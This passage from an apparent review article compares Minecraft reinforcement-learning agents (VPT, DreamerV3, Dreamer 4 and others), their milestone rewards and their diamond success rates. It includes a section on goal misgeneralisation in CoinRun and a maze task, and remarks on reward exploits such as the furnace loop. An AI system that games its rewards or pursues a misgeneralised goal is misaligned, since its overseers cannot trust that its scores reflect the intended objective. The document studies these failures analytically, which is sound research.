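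Other researchers have mostly built on the cloned models and the recordings. *STEVE-1* (2023) turned VPT into an agent that follows written instructions, using $60 of computing. The agent reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks but struggled with longer ones. *GROOT* (2023) attributes the original VPT models' low rankings on a benchmark of varied Minecraft tasks to their inability to accept instructions. *OpenHA* (2025) used VPT and agents trained on its data as baselines on more than 800 tasks. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) trained on the freelancers' recordings four years after their release.

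Comparisons with VPT depend on which VPT model they use. Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer 4 with two of the cloned models. Those models' poor results do not reflect the performance of the agent trained with reinforcement learning, which made iron pickaxes in most of its ten-minute games. OpenAI describes the versions trained on rewards as less general than the cloned ones but much faster at progressing through the tech tree. In the published version of their paper, Baker and colleagues call the reward function "handcrafted" and hope that others will combine VPT with more general rewards.

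## Dreamer 4: milestones as data filter, reward, prompt and score

OpenAI's VPT agent found diamonds only after training on rewards in about 1.4 million games. Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues presented in September 2025, found a few without playing the game before its final test. It learned from 2,541 hours of the freelancers' recordings that OpenAI had released. Dreamer 4 used the milestones in more ways than any of the earlier agents did. They determined which recordings it copied, what rewards it earned during training and which task it received next during the test, and its results are also reported by milestone.

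### Practising inside a model of the game

Training begins with a two-billion-parameter world model. Like DreamerV3's, it predicts compressed images, but it learns from the recordings instead of the agent's own play. A person can play inside it as if it were the game. Hafner and colleagues had someone try 16 tasks this way, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and the player completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the world model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in its predicted inventory sometimes blur or change.

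Dreamer 4 then adds an input that names one of 20 tasks, and trains the network to also predict, from the recordings, what the person did next and whether the task succeeded. Predicting the person's actions, which is called behavioural cloning, produces an agent that can already play, and predicting success produces a reward model.

Finally the agent practises. From a moment in the recordings, the world model predicts what the agent's own actions would lead to, and the reward model marks the successes. As in DreamerV3, a critic estimates how much reward to expect. Let $D^+$ be the imagined moments that turned out at least as well as this estimate and $D^-$ those that turned out worse. Training minimises

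$$L = \frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\log\pi(a\mid s)\;-\;\frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\log\pi(a\mid s)\;+\;\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ a frozen copy of the cloned policy, $N$ the number of imagined moments, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$. The agent becomes more likely to repeat actions from $D^+$ and less likely to repeat those from $D^-$. The KL term is the same kind of penalty that VPT used, with the two policies swapped. VPT's version mainly punished dropping a human habit, while this one mainly punishes doing things that people almost never do. That suits practice in an imperfect model, where a strange action might succeed only because the model predicts it wrongly.

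The formula uses whether an outcome beat the estimate, but not by how much. Multiplying the reward for diamonds by a thousand would change nothing, because the estimates would grow in proportion. Unlike the three earlier schedules, Dreamer 4 did not require its designers to decide how many logs a diamond is worth.

### From the event log to the reward

Twelve of the 20 tasks are the usual milestones. The other eight are mining coal, placing and opening a crafting table, placing and opening a furnace, and using each of the three pickaxes. Hafner and colleagues used the log of game events that comes with OpenAI's recordings to mark each success with a yes-or-no reward.

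The same log determines which recordings the agent copies. Half of the training sequences are drawn at random from all the recordings, and the other half contain a success at one of the tasks. The agent clones human actions only from the half with successes. The world model learns only from the random half, because training it mostly on successes would make it predict success too often. A recording of a freelancer decorating a house for an hour can therefore teach Dreamer 4 how the game works, but has little influence on how it acts. Because of this filter, the milestones influence even an agent trained by cloning alone.

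The filter may also help weight the milestones, as reward sizes did in earlier schedules. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* describes Mirror, an agent from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose designers filtered much the same recordings in a similar way. They found 153 hours of play leading up to cobblestone but only 9.5 hours leading up to a diamond. Hafner and colleagues don't say how they balanced their tasks. If they sampled successes as often as they occur in the recordings, Dreamer 4 had far more practice at getting cobblestone than at getting diamonds.

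On their project page, Hafner and colleagues say the reward model accurately identifies success even in imagined scenes. If it were wrong, the agent might learn to produce scenes that the model wrongly classifies as success. Unlike MineRL's furnace loop, this would not raise the agent's score, because the results count items in the real game. In this respect the set-up is safer than the earlier ones.

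### Twenty-five prompts

During the test, the agent receives one task at a time, in an order that the researchers fixed in advance.

| Stage | Prompts, in order |
|---|---|
| Wood | Mine 10 logs; craft 20 planks; craft a crafting table; place it; craft 4 sticks; craft a wooden pickaxe; use it |
| Stone | Mine 3 cobblestones; craft 4 planks; craft a crafting table; place it; craft 4 sticks; craft a stone pickaxe; use it |
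| Iron | Mine 3 iron ore; mine 8 cobblestones; craft 4 planks; craft a crafting table; place it; craft a furnace; craft 3 iron ingots; craft 2 sticks; craft an iron pickaxe; use it |
| Diamond | Mine diamonds, without limit |

The list gives the agent a good deal of guidance on what to collect and when. Its eleven cobblestones and three blocks of ore are exactly what the recipes require. It also includes collecting wood for three crafting tables before going underground, so an agent that leaves its table on the surface can build another. VPT's agent had to learn such things from its rewards, and a shortage of wood may have kept it from making more diamond pickaxes.

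None of the prompts includes placing the furnace or finding fuel, so the agent has to do both on its own when prompted for ingots. It also has to find the trees and ore and work the menus with the mouse.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* points out that the Dreamer 4 paper doesn't explain what moves the agent from one prompt to the next, and that the inventory doesn't show whether the agent has used its stone pickaxe. A program that reads the game's event log could detect this. If the researchers used one, the agent, which otherwise sees only the screen, also received outside information about when each step was complete.

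### What practice added

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 60-minute episodes. The table gives percentage success rates for the agents most useful for understanding the method. One of these agents starts from Gemma 3, a Google model trained on images and text.

| Agent | Prompts | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from scratch | No | 33.8 | 8.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
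| Cloning from scratch | Yes | 86.5 | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 + cloning | Yes | 94.1 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0 |
| World model + cloning | No | 77.3 | 38.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| World model + cloning | Yes | 97.3 | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Dreamer 4 (world model + cloning + practice) | Yes | 96.6 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of practice, since both agents use the same world model, recordings and prompts. Practice changes only the small parts of the network that choose actions and estimate rewards. It makes almost no difference to the success rate for the stone pickaxe, which the cloned agent already made in nine episodes out of ten, but it raises the rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent. Practice also cuts the average time to a stone pickaxe from 8.9 to 6.7 minutes.

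The three prompted behavioral cloning agents differ mainly in their pretraining. Learning to predict Minecraft video was better preparation than Gemma 3's much larger general pretraining, and both were far better than training from scratch.

The diamond counts, seven against none, are weaker evidence. Dreamer 4 had an iron pickaxe in 290 episodes and the cloned agent in 169, so Dreamer 4 had more opportunities to mine a diamond. If the two were equally good at finding one once they had the pickaxe, Dreamer 4 would still have a 4 per cent chance of getting all seven. Against the Gemma 3 agent, which had a pickaxe in 112 episodes, the chance would be 10 per cent. So practice clearly helped the agent make iron pickaxes, and probably helped it search for diamonds too.

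Dreamer 4's main weakness is still the search for diamonds. In the episodes where it made an iron pickaxe, it did so after 13 minutes on average, which left about 45 minutes to search, but it found a diamond in only one in 41 of them. The prompts may be partly responsible, because an agent that dies respawns without its pickaxe, and the published list never returns to an earlier step, so the agent would not be prompted to make a new one. Mirror uses a program that checks the inventory and goes back to whatever is missing. A version of its agent that also learned only from recordings found diamonds in 5.5 per cent of 128 episodes, although it differs from Dreamer 4 in many other ways.

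Hafner and colleagues report the success rate for each item rather than a total, so readers can see the effect of practice. Practice would have raised the average score by 4 per cent (from 8.4 to 8.7) with one point per item, as in DreamerV3's schedule, but by 29 per cent (from 198 to 256) with MineRL's values.

### Who chose the order?

The prompts made a bigger difference than practice did. The cloned world-model agent made an iron pickaxe in 169 of 1,000 episodes with prompts, but a version trained and tested without them did so in only one. Prompts also account for part of Dreamer 4's lead over the VPT models, which were not prompted. The unprompted agent cloned from scratch is a fairer comparison, and it still made wooden pickaxes in a third of its episodes, while neither VPT model made any.

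This doesn't prove that the agent can't work out the order. An unprompted clone has no particular reason to go for a diamond, because the people it copies had many different aims. A better test would give the finished Dreamer 4 agent the diamond prompt from the start, but Hafner and colleagues don't report one. The agent would probably fail, because players in the recordings of diamond mining already have an iron pickaxe, so it has had little chance to learn that the prompt could also mean chopping a tree.

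Hafner and colleagues write that the diamonds demonstrate "successful long-horizon strategies in complex environments". The agent plays for about twenty minutes and chooses over 20,000 actions to get a diamond. But the average times suggest that it needs only about a minute and a half or less to get from one milestone to the next, except when it is searching for iron ore or diamonds. The strategy that connects these stretches comes from the researchers' list of milestones. The agent cannot yet find such goals itself, and the researchers name "automatically discovering goals to break up long tasks" as future work.

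Other agents can work out the order of milestones themselves. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four language-model agents a single goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final monster. The agents divided up the work, had diamonds within two hours and killed the dragon after 27 hours. However, they played by writing programs with ready-made commands for walking, digging and crafting, so they didn't have to interpret the screen or control a mouse, which is most of the work in Dreamer 4.

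### A swarm that earns up to 140 points

Researchers still combine reward and score in the older way. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi et al., 2026) trains three agents to share control of one Minecraft player and make an iron pickaxe. The Logger gathers wood, the Miner digs and the Smith crafts. All three bid at each turn, and the highest bidder gives an instruction such as "chop down the nearest tree". A separate network, STEVE-1, carries out the instruction for two seconds, but the game server performs crafting directly. An episode has 120 turns, or about four minutes of play.

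| Event | Points each | Most times rewarded | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine a log | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Craft planks | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Craft a crafting table | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Open the crafting table | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Craft a stick | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Craft a wooden pickaxe | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Mine cobblestone | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Craft a stone pickaxe | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Craft a furnace | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Mine iron ore | 4 | 3 | 12 |
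| Smelt an iron ingot | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Craft an iron pickaxe | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| **Total** | | | **140** |

The limits on repeats prevent anything like the furnace loop. Every prompt explains the route from logs to the iron pickaxe, so the order of the steps is again part of the input, this time in words. The swarm still has to learn whose turn it is. Before reinforcement learning, the Logger still took about 80 per cent of the turns at the end of an episode. Afterwards it took 45 per cent, and the Miner's share rose from 10 to 40 per cent.

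Xu and colleagues' main measure is the average episode reward, which is also what the agents train on. In 32 worlds not used in training, the swarm averaged 41.5 points, while a single agent trained with the same amount of computing averaged 20.3. Another 2026 paper, *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, also uses the sum of milestone rewards as its measure on the diamond task.

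The swarm's lead is real, since the single agent pursued the same points, but the size of that lead is less meaningful. Xu and colleagues report that bidding beat the best alternative way of sharing turns by 63.4 per cent, a figure that would change if a stone pickaxe earned 10 points instead of 20. They acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of its rewards, but their score can't be used to check that quality because it is made up of the same rewards.

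The average also does not show how often the swarm completed its task. An episode in which the swarm makes an iron pickaxe normally earns nearly all of the 140 points, so an average of 41.5 means it succeeded in at most about 30 per cent of episodes. The true rate could be much lower if many episodes ended with stone tools.

Xu and colleagues also report a measure that does not use points, the share of worlds in which at least one of three attempts reached an item. For the stone pickaxe, it was about 69 per cent with three agents and 94 per cent with twelve. Like a discovery rate, it requires only one success, so the success rate per attempt with three agents could be anywhere from 23 to 69 per cent.

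## Why diamond rates from different papers do not compare

Researchers measured the share of games that end with a diamond under such different conditions that a higher rate often doesn't mean a better method. This is true even though a success rate, unlike a score, doesn't depend on anyone's choice of points. *Align-RUDDER* (2020) describes the earliest agent in the table, which received a reward only for the diamond.

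| Player | Diamond rate | Time limit | Controls | Crafting | Human data | Practice in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome, 2021 | 21% | 15 min | 20 designed actions, some masked | Single command | None described | About 4 years |
| VPT after reinforcement learning | Almost 20% | 10 min | Mouse and keyboard | Menus | 70,000 hours of video, 1,962 hours of recordings | About 27 years |
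| People in VPT's study | 15% | 10 min | Mouse and keyboard | Menus | Not applicable | Varied |
| Dreamer 4 | 0.7% | 60 min | Mouse and keyboard | Menus | 2,541 hours of recordings | None |
| DreamerV3 | 0.4% | 30 min | 25 actions, faster block breaking | Single command | None | 58 days |
| Align-RUDDER | 0.1% | 15 min | Simplified | Single command | Ten recordings | Up to 111 hours |

### Sixty presses for one log

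With a mouse and keyboard, an agent needs 60 attack actions in a row, or three seconds, to get one log. Hafner and colleagues point out that briefly switching to another key resets the progress, so an agent that randomly attacks half the time has a $(1/2)^{60}$ chance of getting the log in 60 actions.

Even agents that have learned what to do with a tree can fail to complete such runs, because they draw each action at random from the probabilities that the network gives. An agent that attacks with 95 per cent probability at every step completes only 4.6 per cent of them. At 99 per cent, it completes 55 per cent.

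DreamerV3's designers avoided long runs of attack actions by setting MineRL's "break speed multiplier" to 100. If the multiplier divides the breaking time, a log takes one action. They credit the idea to Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), but *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* describes a slightly different aid. Its agent has a "channel attack" action that keeps attacking for a fixed number of steps, fewer with a better tool. The game also repeats most of the agent's other choices for four steps, which would shorten the run of attacks even without the special action.

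| Aid | Choices in a row for one log | Chance if the agent attacks half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1 in $10^{18}$ |
| Each choice lasts four steps | 15 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Channel attack, or blocks break 100 times faster | 1 | 1 in 2 |

Channel attack reduces the number of decisions the agent has to make, but breaking a log still takes three seconds. The block-breaking speed multiplier also shortens that time, so DreamerV3's agent can dig through far more rock in its 30 minutes than a player in the normal game could. Hafner and colleagues list the faster block breaking as a limitation of their work.

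They also changed jumping. In MineRL, the agent has to hold the jump key for more than one step, but an agent choosing evenly among 25 actions would pick "jump" twice in a row only once in 625 tries. When the agent picks "jump", they therefore keep the key pressed for 200 milliseconds, or four steps.

### Commands that hint at the recipe

The VPT and Dreamer 4 agents craft as people do, by opening a menu and moving items with the mouse. At each step, Dreamer 4 decides separately on 23 keyboard actions and picks one of 121 mouse actions, which allows about a billion combinations. DreamerV3's agent picks one of only 25 actions and can craft an item with a single action.

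The list of those 25 actions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, also gives the agent part of the solution. Thirteen of them make, place or equip an item on the route to a diamond. None makes anything off the route, such as a sword or a boat, so the agent can't waste wood on those items. It still has to discover the order and how many of each item it needs.

Kanervisto and colleagues report that in the 2021 competition, the WinOrGoHome team designed 20 actions and used its knowledge of Minecraft to mask some of them at times (make them temporarily unavailable). They write that this "largely sped up the exploration". Kanitscheider and colleagues masked crafting, equipping and placing commands that would have failed at that moment, so their agent never wasted a turn trying to make a furnace without stone. WinOrGoHome's agent also received the mask as an input, and could get the list of available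 actions directly from it.

The team also added its own, more detailed rewards. Together, these aids helped make up for how rarely an agent gets to practise crafting a tool.

The runner-up, X3, needed even less learning. Its designers wrote fixed rules for every stage except chopping trees, with compound actions such as "clear-nearby-ore-vein". They also used screen colours to recognise certain blocks and avoid death. X3 found diamonds in 10 per cent of games, 25 times DreamerV3's rate. A fairly high diamond rate is therefore possible with simplified controls and hardly any learning.

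### Practice and the clock

WinOrGoHome's agent trained on 2.5 billion frames, 25 times as many as DreamerV3's. VPT's agent first learned from videos, then practised about 170 times as much as DreamerV3's. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3 collected diamonds more often as training went on, so its diamond rate of 0.4 per cent partly reflects when they stopped training.

Differences in time limits can change the ranking. WinOrGoHome has a slightly higher success rate per game than VPT's agent, but if every game ran to its limit, VPT's agent would have about 1.2 successful games per hour of play and WinOrGoHome would have 0.84. Dreamer 4 also has a higher rate per game than DreamerV3, but it would have 0.7 successful games per hundred hours, compared with 0.8 for DreamerV3.

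Converting the results to hourly rates doesn't make them comparable either, because every new game begins with several minutes of making tools. A slow agent has a much better chance of finding a diamond in one 60-minute game than in six ten-minute games. Dreamer 4 took 13 minutes on average to make an iron pickaxe in the games where it made one, so it would probably have found almost no diamonds within VPT's limit.

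The games also end differently. Death ends the attempt in MineRL and for DreamerV3, while VPT's agent comes back to life and continues.

### A curriculum over 107 items

Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted to know how many of 107 items an agent could learn to fetch on request. The agent has five minutes to get the requested item and earns one point for it. It then gets a new request in the same world and keeps its inventory. A game lasts up to 30 minutes but ends early if the agent dies or fails twice in a row. The next game has a 50 per cent chance of starting with the old inventory.

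When the researchers chose requests at random, the agent learned only 17 items, because it spent most of its time on requests it had no hope of fulfilling. Their curriculum instead favours items on which the agent's success rate is changing. For each item it keeps a fast-moving average of the success rate, $p_{\text{fast}}$, and a slower one, $p_{\text{slow}}$, and calculates

$$LP = \left|f(p_{\text{fast}}) - f(p_{\text{slow}})\right|, \qquad f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{p + 0.1\,(1-2p)}$$

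The function $f$ gives more weight to changes at low success rates, so a rise from 10 to 20 per cent counts about eight times as much as a rise from 60 to 70 per cent. About 90 per cent of the requests go to the roughly 20 per cent of items with the highest values. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, the agent also returns to practising an item when its success rate falls, before it forgets the item completely.

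The agent also earned a bonus for collecting items that nobody had requested, which raised the number of learned items from 17 to 43. An item counted as learned if the agent succeeded in more than 5 per cent of requests for it. Limiting the bonus to items that the agent obtained in less than 10 per cent of requests raised the number to about 70, and adding the curriculum raised it to 82.

Those 82 items include a few that require diamonds, so the agent must have been getting diamonds by mid-2021. But its success rates don't belong in the table above, because when the agent is asked for a diamond, it may already be underground with an iron pickaxe, possibly one kept from the previous game. Kanitscheider and colleagues don't give a diamond rate for games that all start with an empty inventory.

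### Which comparisons hold up

The comparisons within each paper are mostly fair. DreamerV3 and the three methods it was compared with had the same actions, rewards and block-breaking speed. Kanitscheider and colleagues tested their bonuses and curriculum in the same game with the same controls, though they ran each version only once. The Dreamer 4 variants played under the same 60-minute limit. WinOrGoHome and X3 also competed under the same rules, so their results show which entry found more diamonds. They don't show which learned better, because X3's designers had programmed most of its behaviour.

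Researchers have been less careful when comparing their results with those in other papers. In the first version of the DreamerV3 preprint, Hafner and colleagues write that VPT achieved a 2.5 per cent success rate for diamonds using 720 GPUs for nine days, while DreamerV3 needed 17 GPU days. But 2.5 per cent is VPT's rate for diamond pickaxes, and its rate for diamonds is almost 20 per cent. DreamerV3 did use much less computing, but its agent never had to learn to use a mouse and menus, as VPT's did.

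Baker and colleagues cite only a diamond rate of about 0.1 per cent for earlier agents, although WinOrGoHome had reached 21 per cent the year before. Hafner and colleagues write that Dreamer 4 outperformed VPT's cloned agent with 100 times less data. They count 270,000 hours of video for VPT, but Baker and colleagues had filtered the video down to about 70,000 hours before training, so the ratio is closer to 28.

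DreamerV3's own results also differ between versions of the paper. In the first version, 24 of 40 runs found a diamond, in 50 episodes altogether. Each run contained at least 2,777 episodes, so at most 0.045 per cent of all training episodes produced a diamond. The later version reports diamonds in all ten runs and a rate of 0.4 per cent at the end of training. The rates differ partly because the first is averaged over whole runs and the second is measured only at the end, but the share of runs without any diamonds also fell, from 16 in 40 to none in ten.

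Diamond rates from different papers can still show which agent plays better if the one with the higher rate also faced harder conditions. VPT's agent had harder controls than DreamerV3's and a third as much time per game, yet it found diamonds in about fifty times as large a share of its games. Respawning after death helped it, but can hardly explain such a large gap. This doesn't show that VPT is the better learning method, because its agent also had human videos and far more practice.

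The diamond rates of Dreamer 4 (0.7 per cent) and DreamerV3 (0.4 per cent) do not show which agent is better. Dreamer 4 had harder controls, but it also had human recordings, a list of prompts and twice as much time per game. The difference could also be chance, because Dreamer 4's seven diamonds in 1,000 games are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4 per cent.

### How several agents could be first

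| Agent or team | Claimed first | Earlier results outside the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Align-RUDDER, 2020 | A diamond by a "pure learning method" | ForgER++, which used a hand-made rule to choose its sub-goals |
| Top introductory-track teams, 2021 | A diamond in a MineRL competition | Agents outside the competition |
| VPT, 2022 | Diamond tools | Agents that only obtained diamonds |
| DreamerV3, 2023 | Diamonds "from scratch without human data or curricula" | VPT, and the agent trained with Kanitscheider and colleagues' curriculum |
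| Dreamer 4, 2025 | Diamonds purely from recorded play | Agents that practised in the game |

Most of these claims can be true at once, because each adds a condition that earlier agents didn't meet. The conditions often describe a real advance. Align-RUDDER, for example, did without rewards for the earlier items. It lined up ten recordings of successful games with ClustalW, a program biologists use to compare genetic sequences, and turned the events the recordings shared into sub-goals, which produced 31 sub-tasks. A diamond rate of 0.1 per cent means the agent completed each sub-task about 80 per cent of the time on average, since $0.8^{31} \approx 0.001$. ForgER++ had already found diamonds in 0.0667 per cent of games, so Align-RUDDER's claim depends on the word "pure".

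VPT's claim to be first may be less secure, because Kanitscheider and colleagues' agent learned a few diamond items. At least one of these must have been something other than the diamond itself, and it could have been a tool. The narrower claim that VPT was the first agent with a reported success rate for diamond pickaxes is easier to defend.

Whether DreamerV3 was the first to collect diamonds depends on how the claim is worded. The description of its environment calls it the first reinforcement learning algorithm to do so without human data or "manually" crafted curricula. Kanitscheider and colleagues' agent had met that condition two years earlier, since it used no human data and its curriculum was automatic. The DreamerV3 preprint's wording, "without human data or curricula", excludes that agent because it used a curriculum.

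Even that phrase doesn't clearly rule out WinOrGoHome's agent. Kanervisto and colleagues describe its training as "end-to-end reinforcement learning" and mention neither human recordings nor a curriculum. Elsewhere in the preprint, Hafner and colleagues say that earlier approaches needed human data or "domain-specific heuristics", which would cover WinOrGoHome's masks and extra rewards. But DreamerV3's 25 actions and faster block breaking are also specific to Minecraft. A stronger argument for DreamerV3's novelty is that its learning algorithm ran with the same settings as in more than 150 other tasks, whereas WinOrGoHome built its system for this task.

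## Tests that separate ability from the rewarded milestones

Hafner argues that DreamerV3 can't rely on a memorised route because every episode takes place in a new random world. This is the best argument for taking milestone scores seriously. But the same items earn rewards in training and count in the test, so a milestone score can't show whether an agent could use its skills for any other goal. To find that out, researchers have to change the goal or test agents that never trained on the milestones.

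### Skilled at the wrong thing

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left end of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to a random place. The agent still competently reached the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

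They call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent's skill carries over to a new setting, but it pursues a different goal from the one that earned the reward. An agent that got stuck or died would show a failure of skill instead. To make the difference precise, they compare two explanations for the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

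The first sum is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward $R$, and the second is its probability if the agent is following some unoptimised program $d$. In both, $\eta$ measures the prior plausibility of each candidate. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting, but the pursuit of some reward explains its behaviour better than an unoptimised program does.

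CoinRun generates its levels at random, as Minecraft does its worlds, but testing the agent on new levels with the coin still at the right-hand end would never have revealed the problem. Langosco and colleagues even list a varied training environment among the conditions for goal misgeneralisation, because an agent trained on a few fixed levels memorises its moves and gains no general skill that it could apply to the wrong goal. Random worlds help to make an agent skilled, but they do not settle what goal it uses that skill to pursue.

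A middling score can also hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59 per cent of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The remedy is to vary what training otherwise holds fixed. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. MineRL, VPT and DreamerV3 all use fixed reward schedules. The equivalent in Minecraft would be to vary which items earn a reward, as Kanitscheider and colleagues did when they asked for 107 different items.

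Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues more closely resembles Minecraft's tech tree. The agent collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and fetching them delayed its rewards.

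A Minecraft agent that made a furnace it didn't need would look similar to the CoinRun agent, but it would be doing what its reward encourages, because the milestone schedules reward the furnace itself. Goal misgeneralisation would be a further problem, and ordinary milestone scores can't reveal either problem. CoinRun shows that playing well in new worlds doesn't prove an agent has learned the right goal, but it doesn't show that any Minecraft agent has failed to do so.

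### Retraining VPT's agent to survive

One group of researchers tried to give VPT's agent new goals by training it further on different rewards. In their main experiment, they took the agent that had learned to make diamond pickaxes and rewarded it for exploring and staying alive.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each step alive | 0.0002 |
| Entering a new patch of four by four blocks | 2 |
| Entering a new biome, such as a desert or a forest | 100 |
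| Each unit of damage | −2 |
| Death | −300 |

They also started 70 per cent of the games at night, when monsters are more common, because an agent that kept dying at night and restarting by day would get little practice in the dark. They say the agent learned to reach new areas, avoid monsters and falls, and adjust its behaviour to the time of day.

That suggests its skills are not tied to the list of items, but the evidence is thin because the researchers describe the behaviour without giving survival rates. The agent is also rewarded far more for exploring than for surviving. Staying alive for a whole Minecraft day, or 24,000 steps, earns 4.8 points, less than walking into three new patches of ground. Survival matters mainly because the penalty for dying equals the reward for reaching 150 new patches.

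A second experiment rewarded the agent only for items: 1 point for common ones such as dirt, 5 for coal, planks or iron ore, and 25 for rarer ones. It tested whether the agent would learn to stay alive in order to collect more. The agent gathered items well, but it kept dying of hunger or at night, and it never learned to eat or build a shelter.

VPT's original training may explain this. Its games lasted ten minutes, or 12,000 steps, and night begins at about step 13,000 of a Minecraft day. If the games started in the morning, as new worlds normally do, they ended before dark. Ten minutes is also too short for hunger to matter much, and death only sent the agent back to its starting area. An agent could therefore score very well on VPT's milestones without having to survive a night.

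In a third experiment, the researchers tried to train an agent to make an iron sword, which uses much the same materials as an iron pickaxe. This time they started from a cloned VPT model that had practised the early game. They divided the task into five stages, each with rewards for different materials, and passed the network from one stage to the next. The network made no meaningful progress. Depending on the settings, it either behaved as it had before this training or wandered at random.

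The researchers suspect that the network had acquired its own goal of imitating people and resisted the new one. A simpler explanation is that it had too little practice. Each stage lasted 10,000 steps in ten copies of the game, which is at most 83 minutes of play, whereas VPT's agent practised for about 27 years. The rewards may have made things worse. The agent lost 0.1 points at every step and 50 for dying, so 25 seconds without finding anything was penalised as heavily as death. If death ended the game, an agent unlikely to find the next item soon would have scored higher by dying quickly. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the skills needed for an iron pickaxe would carry over to a sword.

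### Asked for a wooden pickaxe

Giving an agent instructions is a more direct way to change its goal. Baker and colleagues tried this with a cloned VPT model that had no training on item rewards. People who record Minecraft videos often say what they are about to do, so the researchers trained the model further on about 17,000 hours of captioned video, with the captions as an additional input. They then gave it sentences such as "I'm going to chop wood" and let it play 1,000 five-minute games with each.

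The model collected significantly more wood, seeds or dirt when its instructions mentioned them, and it travelled further when told to explore or find water. But instructions to pick flowers or hunt animals failed, and telling it to build a house made no visible difference.

They also gave the model a crafting menu with various materials and told it what to make. The instruction had no significant effect. If the model had what it needed for a stone pickaxe and was told to make a wooden one, it often made the stone one.

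The model was copying people, and people who can make a stone pickaxe rarely make a wooden one. It had never earned a reward for a milestone, although this behavior looks like fixation on the next one. Baker and colleagues also attribute the behavior to imitation, since most players follow a fairly consistent path through the early game and the model does what they would probably do next.

An agent can obtain the items in the right order, and even prefer the better tool, without choosing either to suit its goal. In ordinary play, the habit of preferring the better tool would raise a milestone score, since the stone pickaxe comes later on the list. Only an instruction that conflicts with the habit shows that the model isn't choosing its tool to suit the goal. Baker and colleagues did not repeat the test on the agent they had trained with rewards, so it is unknown whether that training would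 strengthen the habit.

### Waterfalls, animal pens and human judges

For many things people do in Minecraft, no count of items could define success. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, set four such tasks for a sister contest to MineRL Diamond:

- find a cave
- make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
- build a pen next to a village house and lure a pair of animals into it
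- build a house in the style of the village, without damaging the village

The agents start with the materials they need, so progress along the tech tree doesn't help. In one task, the agent has to empty a water bucket and take a picture, which it does by throwing a snowball. A program could check whether the bucket has been emptied, but not whether the picture is attractive. Shah and colleagues therefore supplied no reward function, only a written description of each task and recordings of people doing it. Entrants could train their agents by almost any method.

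The organisers have people watch videos of two agents in the same world and say which did the task better. A rating system called TrueSkill turns many of these comparisons into a score for each agent. The organisers then rescale the scores on each task to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and average each agent's scores across the four tasks.

Human judges notice things that an inventory check would miss, such as a wrecked village. An agent also can't raise its score by repeating a rewarded event, because no event earns points. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that judges may give too much weight to unimportant features, and that a second group would not produce exactly the same scores. The ratings are also relative, so the best of ten agents gets a high rating even if none built a recognisable house, whereas a diamond success rate of 0.4 per cent has a fixed meaning.

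*Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the three winning teams in the first contest used very different methods and performed about equally well overall, but their agents were good at different tasks, which a combined score can hide. The contest also drew fewer entrants than MineRL Diamond. The organisers repeated it in 2022 with an emphasis on adapting large pretrained models, as *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes.

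BASALT measures abilities that the milestone list leaves out, but it doesn't test whether one agent can switch between goals, because entrants trained a separate agent for each of the four tasks. The agent judged on building an animal pen had trained on that task, just as DreamerV3 had trained to collect twelve items.

### Finding diamonds by sight

Since 2023, many researchers have used language models to play Minecraft without training them on milestone rewards, so the milestones serve only to score these agents. EviCraft, the benchmark by Yi and colleagues, shows both the benefit of this approach and a new problem that comes with it.

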